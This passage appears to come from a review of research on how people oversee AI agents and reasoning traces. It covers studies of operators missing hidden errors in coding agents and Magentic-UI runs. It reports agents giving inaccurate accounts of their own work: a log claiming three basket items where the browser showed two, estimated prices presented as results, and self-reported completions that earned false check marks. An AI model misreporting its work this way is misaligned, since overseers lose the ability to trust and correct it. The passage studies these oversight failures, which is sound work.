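Palod and colleagues studied people who could not check an answer themselves. They gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that were too hard for most of them to solve. Each participant judged eight answers from DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Twenty-five people saw each type of explanation. The acceptance rates below follow from the study's reported accuracy figures.

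| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Full reasoning trace | 76% | 55% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

In the study by Palod and colleagues, overall accuracy was 60.4% with either the full trace or arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% with neither. These figures don't support so sharp a contrast as the paper draws when it calls traces persuasive but uninformative and says that only the arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong. The trace helped people recognise right answers but barely helped them recognise wrong ones, which was also the usual result of detailed displays in the vehicle-planning experiments. With so few people in each group, differences of a few points could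 easily be due to chance.

### Checking code that looks finished

When a language model works as an agent, it carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and the operator then has to judge the finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to supervise a coding agent on six short tasks each. A third of the agent's programs were correct, a third failed an automatic check, and a third contained an error that the check did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the check did not prove a program correct.

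Participants fixed only 28 of the 71 hidden errors with a recorded outcome. After missing one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. In all but six cases they had gone beyond the automatic check, but in 23 the extra check was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code.

One program added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running it on approved and cancelled charges would not reveal the mistake, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. Participants produced evidence that could reveal a mistake in 35 cases. In five of these, they did not recognise what it meant, like the students in Manzey's experiment who opened the right reading but did not take it in.

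People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden errors that came straight after a failed check, and 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second group had only six people, so this is weak evidence. The study does show that much of the difficulty lies in thinking of the right test, but it did not vary how the agent explained its work, so it cannot show whether a better explanation would have helped.

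### Supervising a long run

An agent that works for hours produces several kinds of record, and each leaves something out.

| What the operator sees | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | A wrong goal or a missing step | Choices the agent makes later |
| Action log | Each search, click and command | Which of many entries matters |
| Summary | The general course of the run | Small errors, and false statements in the agent's own account |
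| Changed files | Exactly what the agent altered | Requirements it never addressed |
| Approval request | An action that is hard to undo | The earlier assumption that led to it |

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that a person who approves an agent's plan cannot catch a wrong detail in a later command. If the agent asks for approval after doing something irreversible, the request only informs the person of what has happened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing outputs alone does not reliably catch agents' errors either.

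Operators can seldom read an agent's whole log. An agent that logs an action every 20 seconds for four hours produces 720 entries, which would take three hours to read at 15 seconds each. If only one entry mattered, an operator who read 36 at random would have a 5% chance of finding it.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research tool for supervising an agent that uses a web browser. The operator can edit the plan, watch the browser, take control of it and approve consequential actions. A running text describes each action and summarizes groups of actions. An icon beside an action opens the screenshot taken at that point, so the operator can compare the agent's description with the page.

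In the first of three studies, 12 employees of a technology company ran several tasks at once. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had not found the youth price and had estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In a pizza-ordering task, the participant believed the log, which listed three items added to the basket, although the browser showed two. Participants found the text long and repetitive, and some doubted a step but decided not to check it.

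The second study compared shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a cited summary that linked its statements to screenshots, and a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants correctly judged 39% of wrong results with the flowchart, 52% with the cited summary and 65% with the checklist. They correctly judged 92%, 83% and 100% of right results, respectively. Each display was used with different tasks, which may explain part of the difference. But participants who accepted a wrong result often wrote that the process had seemed reasonable, and the flowchart showed little else.

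For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full log. Selecting a requirement highlighted the relevant text and screenshot, and another link opened the original website. Twelve new participants reviewed completed runs with either this display or the standard one. Overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Judging from the published averages, participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong results with each display. The whole gain came from correct results: they accepted 22 of 24 with the standard display and all 24 with the new one.

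When participants found an error, they took 230 seconds on average with the new display, down from 271. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6. The green check marks may partly explain this increase. The researchers had placed them according to the agent's own account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as complete got a check mark. The Royal Majesty's map had a similar defect, since it plotted the GPS receiver's estimate of the ship's position as if it were a satellite fix.

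These were reviews of finished runs with a limit of about five minutes, which is easier than following an agent all afternoon. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) finds that most experiments on oversight use artificial checking tasks like these. A second program can also search the log on the operator's behalf. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) presents a test of whether such programs can find consequential choices that the agent did not point out to the user, such as an assumption made when the instructions were incomplete, and locate the evidence for each. Such a program would have suited the aquarium task, where the operator needed to see one estimated price among dozens of steps.

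### Using a trace as evidence

The best reason to read traces is that they often contain clues to an error. If a task is too hard to do without written steps, some of the reasoning has to appear in the trace, as METR found with its harder hints. A trace can also give an operator with a vague doubt something specific to check. An operator who reads "youth price not found, using an estimate" knows which page to open. None of the earlier aircraft and ship aids described above could show a gap in their own information so plainly.

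The argument against relying on reasoning traces is that operators tend to read them for reassurance. In the Magentic-UI studies, people accepted wrong results because the steps looked reasonable, but a reasonable method can still produce a wrong figure. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) finds that 16 of 42 papers on medical AI treated traces as a way to interpret the model, and warns that models may take shortcuts the text does not show. If a hospital adopted such a system on that basis, its doctors could read every step and still not see why the model chose a diagnosis.

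Both arguments are sound, and they apply to different uses. If a trace reveals a guess, a missing source or a contradiction, the operator has good reason to stop and check. The absence of these flaws is much weaker evidence that the answer is right, because the trace may omit something important or misdescribe what the model did. The operator can compare a stated fact with the original page or file. She can also ask the question again without mentioning her suspicion, or ask the opposite question, and see whether the answer changes as it should.

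Checking takes time that the assistant was supposed to save. *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) reports a survey in which one respondent wrote that having to check the results "seems to defeat the purpose of AI", while another checked the links when the task was consequential. Checking in those cases is sensible if the operator can tell which tasks are consequential. During a long agent run, whether a task is consequential may depend on a choice the agent made hours earlier, which the operator will see only if the display shows it.
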